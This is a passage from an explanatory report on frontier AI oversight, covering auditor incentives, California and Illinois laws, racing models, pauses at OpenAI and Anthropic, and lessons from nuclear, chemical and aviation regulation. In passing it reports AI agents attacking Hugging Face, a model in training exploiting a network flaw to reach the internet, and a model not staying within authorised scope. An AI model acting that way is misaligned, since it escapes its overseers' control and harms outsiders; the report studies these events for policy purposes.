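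Evaluators also have an interest in whether audits become compulsory. *Frontier AI Auditing* has contributors from METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and the company behind AIUC-1, all of which could gain work from a mandate. Soder and Oueslati list a larger market for evaluators as one of a mandate's benefits. In response to the objection that qualified assessors are scarce, they argue that guaranteed demand would attract more of them. That is plausible, but audits could also be superficial if demand grows faster than the supply of skilled people.

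A reasonable arrangement would give developers a large say in how to run a test and much less say in when a test is required, who runs it and what the public learns. The Forum's report is most useful on methods, and legislators have more reason to leave out its phrase "where appropriate" than any other part of it.

### California's verification laws and the White House accord

In 2026, California took a different approach from Illinois by regulating the people who check AI companies without requiring large developers to hire them. SB 813 sets up a voluntary system of independent verification organisations under the state's Government Operations Agency, according to the office of Senator McNerney, who wrote the bill. These organisations must have suitable expertise and use credible methods. According to CIO Dive, AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their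 independence, transparency and integrity.

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies pledged to adopt internal controls, use an external auditor and set up a board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding".

| Measure | Must a developer have an outside assessment? | What anyone can enforce |
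|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Yes, if it signs and no exemption applies | The Commission can demand information or access to a model, order a recall and impose fines under the AI Act |
| SB 53 (California) | No, unless its own framework promises one | The attorney general can seek penalties; safety staff can sue over retaliation |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Yes, a yearly compliance audit from 2028 | The attorney general can seek penalties |
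| SB 813 (California) | No | The state can hold verification organisations to its requirements |
| AB 1405 (California) | No | The state can hold registered auditors to its standards |
| White House accord | It has pledged to use an external auditor | Nothing in court |

AB 1405 may have little immediate effect on frontier developers. According to a California legislative analysis, an earlier version covered only audits required by state statute, and SB 53 doesn't require any. If the final law kept that definition, the auditor registry will matter to frontier developers mainly if California later adopts an audit rule like Illinois'. California would already have a list of auditors and standards for them, which Illinois lacks.

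Verification under SB 813 is voluntary, so the bill depends on developers having some other reason to seek it. A developer might do so to satisfy a customer or an insurer, or to show a court that it had been careful. Without such pressure, developers are least likely to seek verification when they have the most to hide.

The accord is the weakest of these measures on paper and provides for no penalties, but state law could give it legal force. If a signatory wrote its pledge to use an external auditor into its safety framework, California could penalise it for not using one. Illinois also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. A company that falsely claimed to have an independent auditor under the accord could face a penalty there.

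## What competition does to safety practice

Even under the new laws, developers largely decide how long to test a model before releasing it. Another month of testing might prevent an accident, but it also gives rivals a month to win customers.

### One more month of testing

Suppose a developer has finished its planned tests and can release the model now or test it for one more month. If it cares only about profit, it will keep testing when

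*pL* + *qv* > *d*

where

- *p* is how much the extra month reduces the probability of an accident
- *L* is the developer's own loss from an accident, such as damages and lost customers
- *v* is the extra profit from buyers who prefer the better-tested model
- *q* is the chance that those buyers can tell which model it is
- *d* is the profit the developer loses by waiting.

In this example, *p* = 0.02, *L* = $500 million, *v* = $60 million, *q* = 0.2 and *d* = $40 million. The extra month saves $10 million in expected accident costs and earns an expected $12 million from buyers. The total benefit of $22 million is less than the $40 million cost of waiting, so the developer releases the model. The table shows the effect of changing one number at a time.

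| What changes | Expected gain from testing | Profit lost by waiting | What pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $10m + $12m = $22m | $40m | Releasing |
| A credible evaluation raises *q* to 0.6 | $10m + $36m = $46m | $40m | Testing |
| Stricter liability raises *L* to $1,500m | $30m + $12m = $42m | $40m | Testing |
| A rule makes rivals wait too, which cuts *d* to $10m | $10m + $12m = $22m | $10m | Testing |

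Only a large change in *q* or *L* would make testing pay. With the other numbers unchanged, *q* must exceed 0.5 or *L* must exceed $1.4 billion. If an accident also brought a $3 million penalty, the most Illinois can seek for a repeat violation, the expected gain from testing would rise by only $60,000.

The value of *q* is probably low now, because few buyers can see how safe a model is. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models a harsher market, in which customers sometimes discover that a team ignored safety and then buy nothing from it. An evaluator that buyers trust would bring the real market closer to the modeled one.

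If a rule makes everyone wait and run the same tests, the developer's model no longer stands out, and *v* may fall to zero. If it does, the expected gain and the cost are both $10 million, and the developer is indifferent. Such a rule would need enforcement, because developers would have little reason of their own to obey it.

### Harm to outsiders

Most seriously, the calculation leaves out harm to people who are neither the developer nor its customers. If the accident would also cost outsiders $3 billion, the extra month would save them $60 million on average, more than the developer loses by waiting. But the developer will still release the model unless it has to compensate them. Hugging Face was such an outsider when OpenAI's agents attacked it.

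Much of *d* isn't a loss to society either, since the sales go to a rival. Society loses whatever users would have gained from having the model a month sooner. That could be substantial, for example if the model helps companies find flaws in their own software, but it differs from the developer's lost profit.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, point out that a disaster could cost more than a company or its insurer can pay. Beyond that amount, a worse accident doesn't increase *L*. They also think it implausible that companies care only about profit. Employees and managers usually don't want to hurt anyone, so a profit-only calculation is close to a worst case.

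The developer also has to guess *p*, because it can't know what another month of tests would find. And *d* depends on what rivals do, which depends on what they expect the developer to do.

### How a race reduces precautions

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models AI development as a race between *n* teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random skill between 0 and *µ* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is its skill minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures how much the teams dislike losing to one another.

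When no team knows its own skill or its rivals' skill, a team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by about *ε*/*µ*. Winning instead of a rival is worth *se* to the team, so its expected gain is *εse*/*µ*. But the team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in that case the cut makes a disaster more likely, for an expected loss of *ε*/*n*. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, at *s* = *µ*/(*en*), so the probability of disaster is 1 − *µ*/(*en*), or zero if *µ* is at least *en*.

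Armstrong and colleagues derive similar formulas for teams that know their own skill and for teams that know everyone's. With *µ* = 1, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity (*e*) | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
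| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More teams and more enmity between them both raise the risk here. But adding teams can lower the risk when skill matters much more than cutting corners and each team knows only its own skill. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

These percentages are not forecasts, because the model assumes a single race with one prize and a disaster that is equally bad for every team. Real developers release a new AI system every few months, can recover from losing a round, and have mostly caused harm far short of disaster. These differences weaken the pressure to sacrifice safety to win, although a developer may also worry less about an accident it expects to survive.

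Some evidence suggests that people behave as the theory predicts. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind in a simplified race chose unsafe development more often. Participants also responded to their opponent's earlier choices, so caution might spread between rivals as carelessness does. But people playing a game have far less at stake than a company's managers, and they don't answer to a regulator or safety team.

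### When rivals can restrain one another

Askell and colleagues describe responsible development as a collective action problem, in which every company would be better off if all were careful but each has a reason not to be. The payoffs to one developer might look like this, in invented units:

| | Rival is careful | Rival is careless |
|---|---|---|
| Developer is careful | 10 | 2 |
| Developer is careless | 12 | 4 |

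The developer gains 2 by being careless, whatever the rival does. The rival reasons the same way, so each ends up with 4 instead of 10. Suppose stricter liability cuts the payoff from being the only careless company from 12 to 8. The developer will then be careful if it thinks the rival is more than 50% likely to be careful too. Liability alone doesn't guarantee that both will be careful, but it gives them a reason to be if they trust each other.

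Askell and colleagues identify five conditions that make cooperation more likely:

- each company trusts the others to cooperate
- the companies gain a lot if all are careful
- a company loses little if it is careful and the others are not
- a company gains little by exploiting the others' care
- all of them lose heavily if nobody is careful.

Their argument assumes that being first brings at least a moderate advantage, which they acknowledge may be false for AI, because latecomers can learn from the leader's research and mistakes. They also note that drug companies have reason to hurry but don't usually race to the bottom on safety. They think the most likely explanation is that regulation, liability and customers make safety failures expensive for those companies. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that racing is in a competitor's own interest, because the prize may be smaller than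 it looks and racing makes opponents more likely to race too.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines when two profit-seeking companies would slow down without a government making them. In its model, safety research advances at a steady speed, and a disaster that would end both companies' profits becomes possible once the leading company's models get ahead of that research. If the danger is low, both companies race. If it is high, racing is no longer stable, but both companies can keep pace with safety research instead of overtaking it. At intermediate levels of danger, either pattern can last, so the outcome depends largely on what each company expects the other to do. Companies that care more about future profits are more likely to hold back.

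Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain if a company can hide its progress for a while, because it can build a lead before its rival notices. Armstrong and colleagues seem to find the opposite, that development is safest when no team knows any team's skill, including its own. The results differ because teams in the older model choose their level of safety once, so a team that learns it has a close rival can only respond by taking more risk. Fudenberg and Koh's companies can watch each other and change speed at any time, so each knows that the other will respond if it speeds up. Frontier development looks more like Fudenberg and Koh's model. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) similarly finds that when the danger is high, companies want to stop only if their rivals stop, and that poor monitoring turns the race into a contest over who gives in first.

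### Signs that competition has weakened safeguards

The clearest written sign is the clause on rivals' releases in the 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. If another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area. It must first confirm that this has happened, and it sets itself three conditions:

- the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
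- OpenAI acknowledges the change publicly
- OpenAI's safeguards remain more protective than the other developer's, and it shares information to support this claim.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause and quoted Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute. OpenAI reasons that a rival's carelessness raises the danger to everyone and limits what OpenAI's own safeguards can achieve. That is true of some harms. If criminals can already get dangerous instructions from one model, a second model's refusal to give them protects fewer people. The argument is much weaker for loss of control, because one company's careless model doesn't make another company's model any less likely to escape.

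The conditions are stricter than the criticism suggests, and OpenAI says it adopted the last one to avoid a race to the bottom. But if every developer had such a clause, the least careful one would determine how far the others could lower their safeguards. Under the framework, OpenAI's internal safety group also considers the risk that other companies' models already pose when it decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. The three conditions, including the public acknowledgement, don't apply to that decision, so a rival's influence on it is less visible.

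In 2018, OpenAI also promised to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence before it did, and to start helping that project. OpenAI could consistently hold both this position and the 2025 clause, because the clause concerns a careless rival.

Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026, when it dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The leader in Armstrong and colleagues' model behaves the same way when every team knows the others' skills, taking more precautions the further ahead it is.

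Amodei has since described the underlying worry, that a developer which slows down may lose its commercial lead. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates what one developer's restraint could achieve. In its scenario, three developers each spend half their computing power on making models more capable, and the probability of a catastrophe is 75%. If one of them almost stops, the other two slow down somewhat and the probability falls to 57%. If all three follow the same rule, it falls to 6%. Restraint by one developer therefore achieves about a quarter of the reduction that a common rule would.

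Gan's result partly supports the view that a unilateral pause does little by itself, but a fall of 18 percentage points would still be an enormous benefit. The figures depend on assumptions about speed and danger that Gan calls illustrative, so the comparison between one developer and three is more useful than any single percentage. Anthropic might also have had reasons unrelated to rivals, such as concluding, after two years of applying its policy, that it had drawn some of the lines in the wrong place.

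The third sign is shorter testing. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* mentions reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. OpenAI gives a technical reason in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), saying that it can now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and so needs automated tests that can keep up.

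Automation could make a short review as good as a long one, particularly when a model differs little from its predecessor. But it doesn't explain the short deadlines for outside evaluators as well. SecureBio had four days with Astra, a short time for a model that OpenAI considered unusually dangerous, and automating OpenAI's own tests doesn't give an outside specialist more time to think.

### The pauses and the shelved release

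Competition does not always stop a developer from slowing down alone, as OpenAI did several times in 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold. Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI had never before paused part of its development over safety.

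OpenAI paused work again after 20 September, when a model in training used a network flaw to reach the internet. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on OpenAI's later account, says that the company halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. It also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, a successor to the model it had released that month. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company pauses training or holds back models when it needs more time to meet its safety standards, and that its new requirements slow down releases.

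The August pause seems to have been costly. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" and estimated that its expanded monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors. It did not publish a dollar figure. Outside experts told Fortune that the computing for its investigation of the Hugging Face attack probably cost $4 million to $15 million, not counting the delay.

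OpenAI said it slowed down in August because of the Hugging Face attack and early evidence that Astra might reach the Critical level for hacking. It told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Forlini adds that OpenAI had already committed in its framework to pausing at the Critical level. If so, a published policy may have constrained OpenAI as METR hoped such policies would when it proposed them in 2023.

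OpenAI may also have had less flattering reasons to wait. It had to repair its research systems after the attack, and some training would probably have stopped even if its managers had cared only about security. Anthropic had also stopped its hacking tests and paused some training that summer, so OpenAI had less to lose by waiting. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that GPT-6.1 Astra had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Taking actions that customers haven't authorised makes a model less useful to them as well as dangerous.

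The pauses therefore fit the profit calculation quite well. If the summer's accidents convinced a developer that another month of work had a 0.06 probability of preventing an accident, instead of 0.02, the expected gain in the illustration would rise from $22 million to $42 million, enough to make waiting profitable. Fudenberg and Koh's model likewise predicts that companies will show more restraint when they face greater danger.

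The pauses were also short. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed on 1 September that the model met the Critical threshold, meaning it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. OpenAI began releasing it that month, with stronger safeguards. A leading developer can evidently stop for weeks after a serious scare, despite competition. Nobody has yet tested whether a developer would stop for six months while its rivals carried on.

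The rival-release clause may also change. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework that contains the clause.

### Safety as a selling point

Competition could also push developers to test more if customers choose the developer they consider safest, which would mean a high value for *qv* in the calculation above. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) observes that public commentary on safety is part of some developers' commercial identity. Altman's quick answer to Amodei's pledge on embedded evaluators also suggests that developers think a reputation for safety is worth competing for.

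A company can want that reputation for reasons other than sales. It may help the company recruit researchers, reassure investors or persuade legislators that strict rules are unnecessary. There is little evidence that buyers pay more for safety.

Even if people reward developers for safety, they can reward only what they notice. A pledge or a well-publicised pause attracts attention, but almost nobody notices a better internal monitor. A developer competing on reputation might therefore spend too much on visible measures.

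### Drift without a decision

The profit calculation assumes that someone at the developer weighs safety against speed. Barkett and colleagues argue that organisations can become unsafe without anyone making that trade-off. They borrow the idea of normalisation of deviance from a study of the 1986 Challenger disaster, in which a space shuttle broke apart soon after launch. Engineers had seen seal damage on earlier shuttle flights, but each safe return made the damage look more acceptable.

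Barkett and colleagues identify four causes of such drift. Under schedule pressure, people who urge caution have to prove the danger. People take past success as evidence of safety. Warnings get lost between departments. Overseers come to depend on the organisations they oversee. Barkett and colleagues find all four in AI development, where developers write their own safety frameworks and judge their own compliance.

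OpenAI's decision to resume testing shortly before the Hugging Face attack fits this description. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that anyone knowingly risked an attack on another company.

If drift is the main problem, raising *L* may not help much, because managers who sincerely believe that an accident is almost impossible won't worry about its cost. Barkett and colleagues instead recommend safety teams that report separately from the people responsible for release dates, and a requirement to show that each new model is safe before it moves to the next stage. OpenAI said in November that it now requires a safety review before each stage.

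The evidence for drift is limited because Barkett and colleagues chose well-documented disasters, which can show how drift works but not how often it ends badly. They also acknowledge that "consistency is not proof". A company that loosens its policy may be drifting, or it may have learned that the old rule was unnecessary.

Learning and drift may be distinguishable by what prompts a policy change. A company that is learning would change its policy after new information about safety, while one that is drifting would loosen it after competitive events, such as a rival's release. OpenAI's stricter rules in August followed an accident and new test results, which looks like learning. Its rival-release clause looks more like drift, because it allows looser rules in response to a competitor's behaviour, and so does a pause that depends on Anthropic's lead. Three examples are too few to judge the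 industry. A proper test could start with Zhu's record of 710 commitments and compare the date of each change with the dates of accidents and rivals' releases.

### Agreements to slow down

If restraint by one developer achieves little, the obvious remedy is for all developers to slow down together. Fudenberg and Koh report that over 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter asking the US government to support international work on ways to pace frontier AI. In August, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, similarly said it was important to start building tools for coordinating "across labs and across countries".

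The letter is evidence that many people in the field want to resist the race, but they gave up little by signing it. It supports the theory in one respect, because the signatories asked for coordination instead of asking each developer to stop alone. Critics answer that government intervention could mainly protect the leading companies and their profits. A limit on speed could do that if it let the leaders keep their position and made it harder for newcomers to catch up.

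The White House Accord doesn't address the speed of AI development. In Gan's model, even if the accord's audits led every developer to spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, the probability of catastrophe would fall only from 75% to 54%. If audits made safety research more productive, developers would respond to the lower danger by racing faster, which would cancel between a quarter and a third of the benefit. The model covers only the incentive to hurry, not how well the audits would catch problems.

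Developers can't simply agree on how fast to develop AI, because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. Askell and colleagues explain that the law exists to preserve competition that helps consumers and to prevent collusion that harms them, such as price fixing. An agreement to delay better models would make customers wait longer for them, even if the motive was safety.

American courts automatically condemn some agreements, such as price fixing, and judge others under the "rule of reason", which weighs an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits. Gan notes that Justice Department guidance applies the rule of reason to qualifying joint ventures and work on standards. Gan also sees a case for treating limits on research speed differently from agreements on prices or output. But Gan is an economist, uses a model that contains no prices, and does not claim that an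 exemption would be harmless.

In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous work, but the court held that antitrust law's rule of reason does not allow a defence based on the idea that competition itself is harmful. AI developers who agreed to slow down because racing is dangerous could end up relying on a similar defence.

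The legal risk depends on how the companies go about it:

- A developer that decides on its own to pause needs no one's permission.
- Companies that write shared testing standards are on fairly safe ground, as long as they don't use the meetings to discuss prices or release dates. Gan cites a law firm's warning that even the Accord's regular meetings on standards may raise antitrust concerns.
- A private agreement to delay releases or limit research carries the most risk.
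- A law that set the same limit for everyone would largely avoid the problem, because the companies would be obeying the government and not one another.

A shared limit would also need checking, since a developer that secretly broke it would gain a lead. Evaluators with inside access could confirm how much computing power each developer was using for research without revealing its plans to rivals. This would also reduce the exchange of sensitive information that worries antitrust authorities.

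## How similar relations work in other industries and in public institutions

Any shared limit on AI development would need someone to check it, and other dangerous industries have decades of experience with checking. American nuclear operators inspect one another's plants. Chemical companies once graded themselves, and aircraft makers employ people who certify parts of their own designs. Britain and the United States have also set up public institutes to test AI models. Five questions bring out how these arrangements differ:

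- Who pays the assessor?
- Who chooses the assessor?
- Who can compel access?
- Who sees the report?
- What follows a failure?

### Nuclear power: inspection by peers

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Later that year, American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect their plants. Every company that runs a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to INPO and pays it dues. Roughly every two years, a team of INPO staff and specialists from other companies' plants visits each site, watches people work and rates the plant.

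INPO doesn't publish these ratings, but a plant's managers still have reason to fear a bad one. Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power* describes a closed session at INPO's annual conference where chief executives see the plants ranked from best to worst. A poor rating can also raise a plant's insurance premiums. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, an insurer that the operators jointly own, requires INPO membership and considers the ratings when it sets premiums.

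*Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994) presents the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) as a surprising success for self-regulation. Rees argues that it succeeded because operators understood after Three Mile Island that an accident at any plant could turn the public and the government against all of them, so each had a stake in how well the others ran their reactors. American law makes part of this stake explicit. If an accident costs more than the plant's own insurance covers, the owners of all the other reactors must contribute, currently up to about $160 million per reactor. A company with ten reactors could owe about $1.6 billion for an accident at another company's plant.

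INPO could also rely on a regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors and can close them. King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, a study of the chemical industry published around 2000, notes that INPO had twice chosen to show the NRC its own assessment of a plant, and that in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown. INPO seldom had to share its assessments with the NRC, because operators knew that it could.

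That threat depends on a regulator willing to act, and some critics doubted that the NRC was. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), a report by the American watchdog group POGO, quotes an NRC official who complained in 1987 that the commission had "essentially left it to the nuclear industry to regulate itself". POGO campaigns against lax oversight and picked quotations that supported its case, but this criticism came from inside the NRC.

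INPO's effect on nuclear safety is hard to measure because the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and every operator joined INPO, leaving no non-members for comparison. Peer inspection missed at least one serious danger. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, damage that neither INPO nor the NRC had caught.

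AI developers are only partly exposed to the consequences of each other's failures. A catastrophe caused by one company's model would probably bring harsh rules for all of them, but a smaller failure can help rivals. Several developers' models broke into outsiders' systems in 2026, but California sued only OpenAI. Most American utilities in the 1980s had local monopolies, so a utility lost no customers by showing its weaknesses to another company's engineers. Anthropic and OpenAI sell to the same businesses, so either could lose customers by doing the same.

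INPO's inspection cycle would also be far too slow for AI, since a developer may release and retire several models in two years. Inspectors would find a frontier developer harder to judge than a nuclear plant, because specialists still disagree about what a well-run developer would look like, while an experienced nuclear engineer can recognise a badly run control room.

A handful of AI developers might organise more easily than dozens of utilities did. King and Lenox discuss the economist Mancur Olson's argument that in a small group, one or two members may value a shared benefit enough to contribute more than their share towards it. But the standards body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are considering would rely on peer pressure, as INPO does, without the threat of action by a licensing regulator to back it up.

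### Chemicals: a club without sanctions

Each chemical company's reputation also depended on the conduct of the others. In 1984, gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%, and the industry's own polls showed that most people didn't distinguish between companies. In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main American trade association, created Responsible Care, a safety and environmental programme that every member had to adopt.

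Responsible Care contained more than 100 management practices, which specified what companies had to do but not what they had to achieve. A member had to keep reducing its waste, for example, but chose its own target. King and Lenox point out that it could comply by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress once a year and its chief executive signed the result, but no outsider had to check it. The association, whose approach one of its board members described as "velvet glove, but no iron fist", could expel a member for persistently ignoring the programme but had never done so.

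King and Lenox tested two predictions about such a club. The first was that members might improve by shaming, imitating and teaching one another, much the same forces that seem to have spread safety frameworks among AI developers. The second was that careless companies might join to hide among careful ones and then make little effort.

The study covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996, a period that began before Responsible Care did. In 1990, 130 of the companies took part, and by 1996 the number had grown to 160. American law required the plants to report their releases of toxic chemicals each year. King and Lenox used these reports for 246 chemicals and calculated

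- toxicity-weighted emissions = the sum, over all chemicals, of pounds released ÷ the number of pounds at which a spill requires emergency action
- relative emissions = a plant's actual emissions − the emissions expected of a plant of its size in its line of business.

The emergency threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol. A plant that released 10 pounds of arsenic and 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol would score 10 + 1 = 11. King and Lenox put the differences from expected emissions on a common scale and averaged them across each company's plants, giving larger plants more weight. They then measured how much each company's relative emissions fell from year to year. One of their statistical models also allowed for fixed differences between companies that the data didn't capture.

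Companies that joined tended to be larger, better known and dirtier than others in the same line of business. King and Lenox found no evidence that joining made them improve faster. Lenox went further in an interview for the *Duke Chronicle*'s *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), which reports that members cut pollution significantly more slowly than the industry as a whole.

Responsible Care wasn't an experiment, so members may have differed from other companies in ways the statistics did not account for. The data cover releases of chemicals, not how well companies prepared for accidents, which the programme also addressed. If members trained their suppliers or raised expectations of everyone, non-members would have improved too, which would hide some of the benefit. Even with these limits, the data don't support the claim that membership identified the better companies, because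 members started out dirtier and did not catch up.

So shared exposure to one accident can't fully explain INPO's success. The chemical industry had that exposure and a similar motive, but it lacked inspections, a ranking and a regulator to which the association could report members that lagged behind. Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, in which King looks back on this research, says that effective programmes rely on pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation, and often on third parties to check compliance. The chemical association later started requiring outside certification.

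AI safety frameworks resemble the Responsible Care codes quite closely, because developers set their own thresholds and usually judge their own compliance. King and Lenox warn that a common standard can act as a "smoke screen" by making companies look more alike than they are. Twelve frameworks with similar headings could mislead buyers in the same way. But state laws now back the frameworks with penalties, so developers face more than informal pressure.

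Nobody could repeat King and Lenox's study on AI companies today. Chemical plants had to report their emissions whether or not they belonged to Responsible Care, and researchers could compare one plant's arsenic emissions with another's. AI has no comparable public record of failures and no agreement on how to weigh them, so outsiders might never know if a similar program among AI developers did as badly as Responsible Care did.

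### Aviation: assessors who work for the manufacturer

Unlike an AI model, an airliner can't enter service in the United States until a regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), has certified its design. But under a programme that Congress requires, the FAA delegates some of the checking to manufacturers, as Good Morning America explains. At Boeing, employees known as authorized representatives confirmed on the FAA's behalf that parts of an aircraft met the agency's rules. Boeing selected these representatives and paid their salaries.

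The FAA certified Boeing's 737 MAX in March 2017. One crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both cases, software called MCAS forced the nose down after a faulty reading from a single sensor. After an 18-month investigation, the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure blamed both Boeing and the FAA in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

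The committee documented several cases in which authorized representatives did not give the FAA important information that could have made the aircraft safer, according to a passage quoted in AirInsight. Business Jet Traveler reports that in 2016 at least one representative raised concerns inside Boeing but did not relay them to the FAA, and that Boeing did not adequately change the design. A representative could have done this without being dishonest. An engineer who sees a problem will naturally tell colleagues first, and once they have discussed it, going to the regulator can feel like an accusation.

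Boeing also withheld a test result that no rule required it to share. In one simulated failure of MCAS, the 737 MAX's automated flight-control system, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond and judged the outcome catastrophic. Federal guidelines assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds.

Having government employees do the checking would not have been enough, because a public salary protects an assessor only if the assessor's superiors are willing to upset the company. Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020) reports a House committee's finding that FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing". The committee called this regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees.

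Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the 737 MAX's certification had complied with the rules. Peter DeFazio, the committee's chairman, replied that the aircraft "was compliant and not safe". An AI developer could likewise pass an Illinois audit with an unsafe model. The MAX was also easier to certify because it was the 12th derivative of an aircraft first certified in 1967, and American rules let a manufacturer concentrate on what it has changed. The European Code of Practice's exemption for models as safe as an earlier one saves work in the same way, but a change that looks modest, as MCAS did, can introduce a new danger.

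Democratic staff wrote the House report, so it is not neutral. But the Transportation Department's Inspector General also investigated, and Congress later passed a bipartisan law, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Statements on DOT Inspector General's Second Report* (2021). The law kept delegation but gave the FAA more control over who could act for it. Keeping delegation seems reasonable, since the committee acknowledged that aviation had become much safer over the previous two decades, when manufacturers were already doing some of the FAA's work.

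AI developers rely on their own staff to check safety even more than Boeing did. Some Boeing employees represented the FAA when they checked the company's work, whereas AI developers' testers do not act for any regulator. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX for 20 months after its second crash, but no American agency has a comparable power to withdraw an AI model.

A few companies dominate both aviation and AI. Boeing and Airbus build most of the world's large airliners, and a regulator that deals with the same company for decades can easily come to see problems as the company does. But everyone agrees that a crash is a failure, and investigators can examine identical aircraft to find the cause. With AI, people may disagree about whether a system failed, and the developer may have replaced the model by the time investigators understand what happened.

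### Public institutes that test AI

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are the closest thing the AI industry has to public inspectors. Taxpayers fund both, so neither depends on developers' fees. However, they cannot order a developer to hand over a model, so they rely on voluntary agreements for access to unreleased ones. Like METR, they therefore have reason to stay on good terms with the companies.

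FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute* reports that the UK's AISI tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in June 2024 and shared the results with the US AI Safety Institute, as it was then called. That August, the American institute signed its own agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, under which it would get access to major new models before and after their release.

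In return, developers get testing by government evaluators, who can draw on secret knowledge about weapons and hacking that private evaluators usually lack. Developers have few other ways to find out whether their models could help someone build a weapon. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a press release from May 2026, says that developers frequently supply models with reduced or no safeguards, that specialists from across government may take part, and that the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

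Public funding also pays for work that no client would buy, such as free guidance that a commercial evaluator has little reason to write for its competitors. AISI belongs to a network of ten public bodies, including ones from Japan, Kenya, Canada and the European Union. The network completed its first guidance for third-party evaluators in 2026, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

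*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, the guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, is practical. For example, it advises evaluators who use software to grade a model's answers to compare a sample of the grades with human judgements. But it covers only automated tests, mostly of what a model can do. It leaves out attempts to defeat safeguards and refers readers elsewhere for the problems specific to testing agents, which caused the accidents of 2026.

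### The American expansion of 2026

In May 2026, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements with CAISI. By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their older agreements, so five large developers now take part, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

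In June, President Trump signed an executive order that asked developers to let the government examine their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The administration settled the details of the hacking tests by early August. *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reported that the White House did not immediately say what it would measure or how it would report the results. If developers grant the full 30 days, the government would have more time than most private evaluators get.

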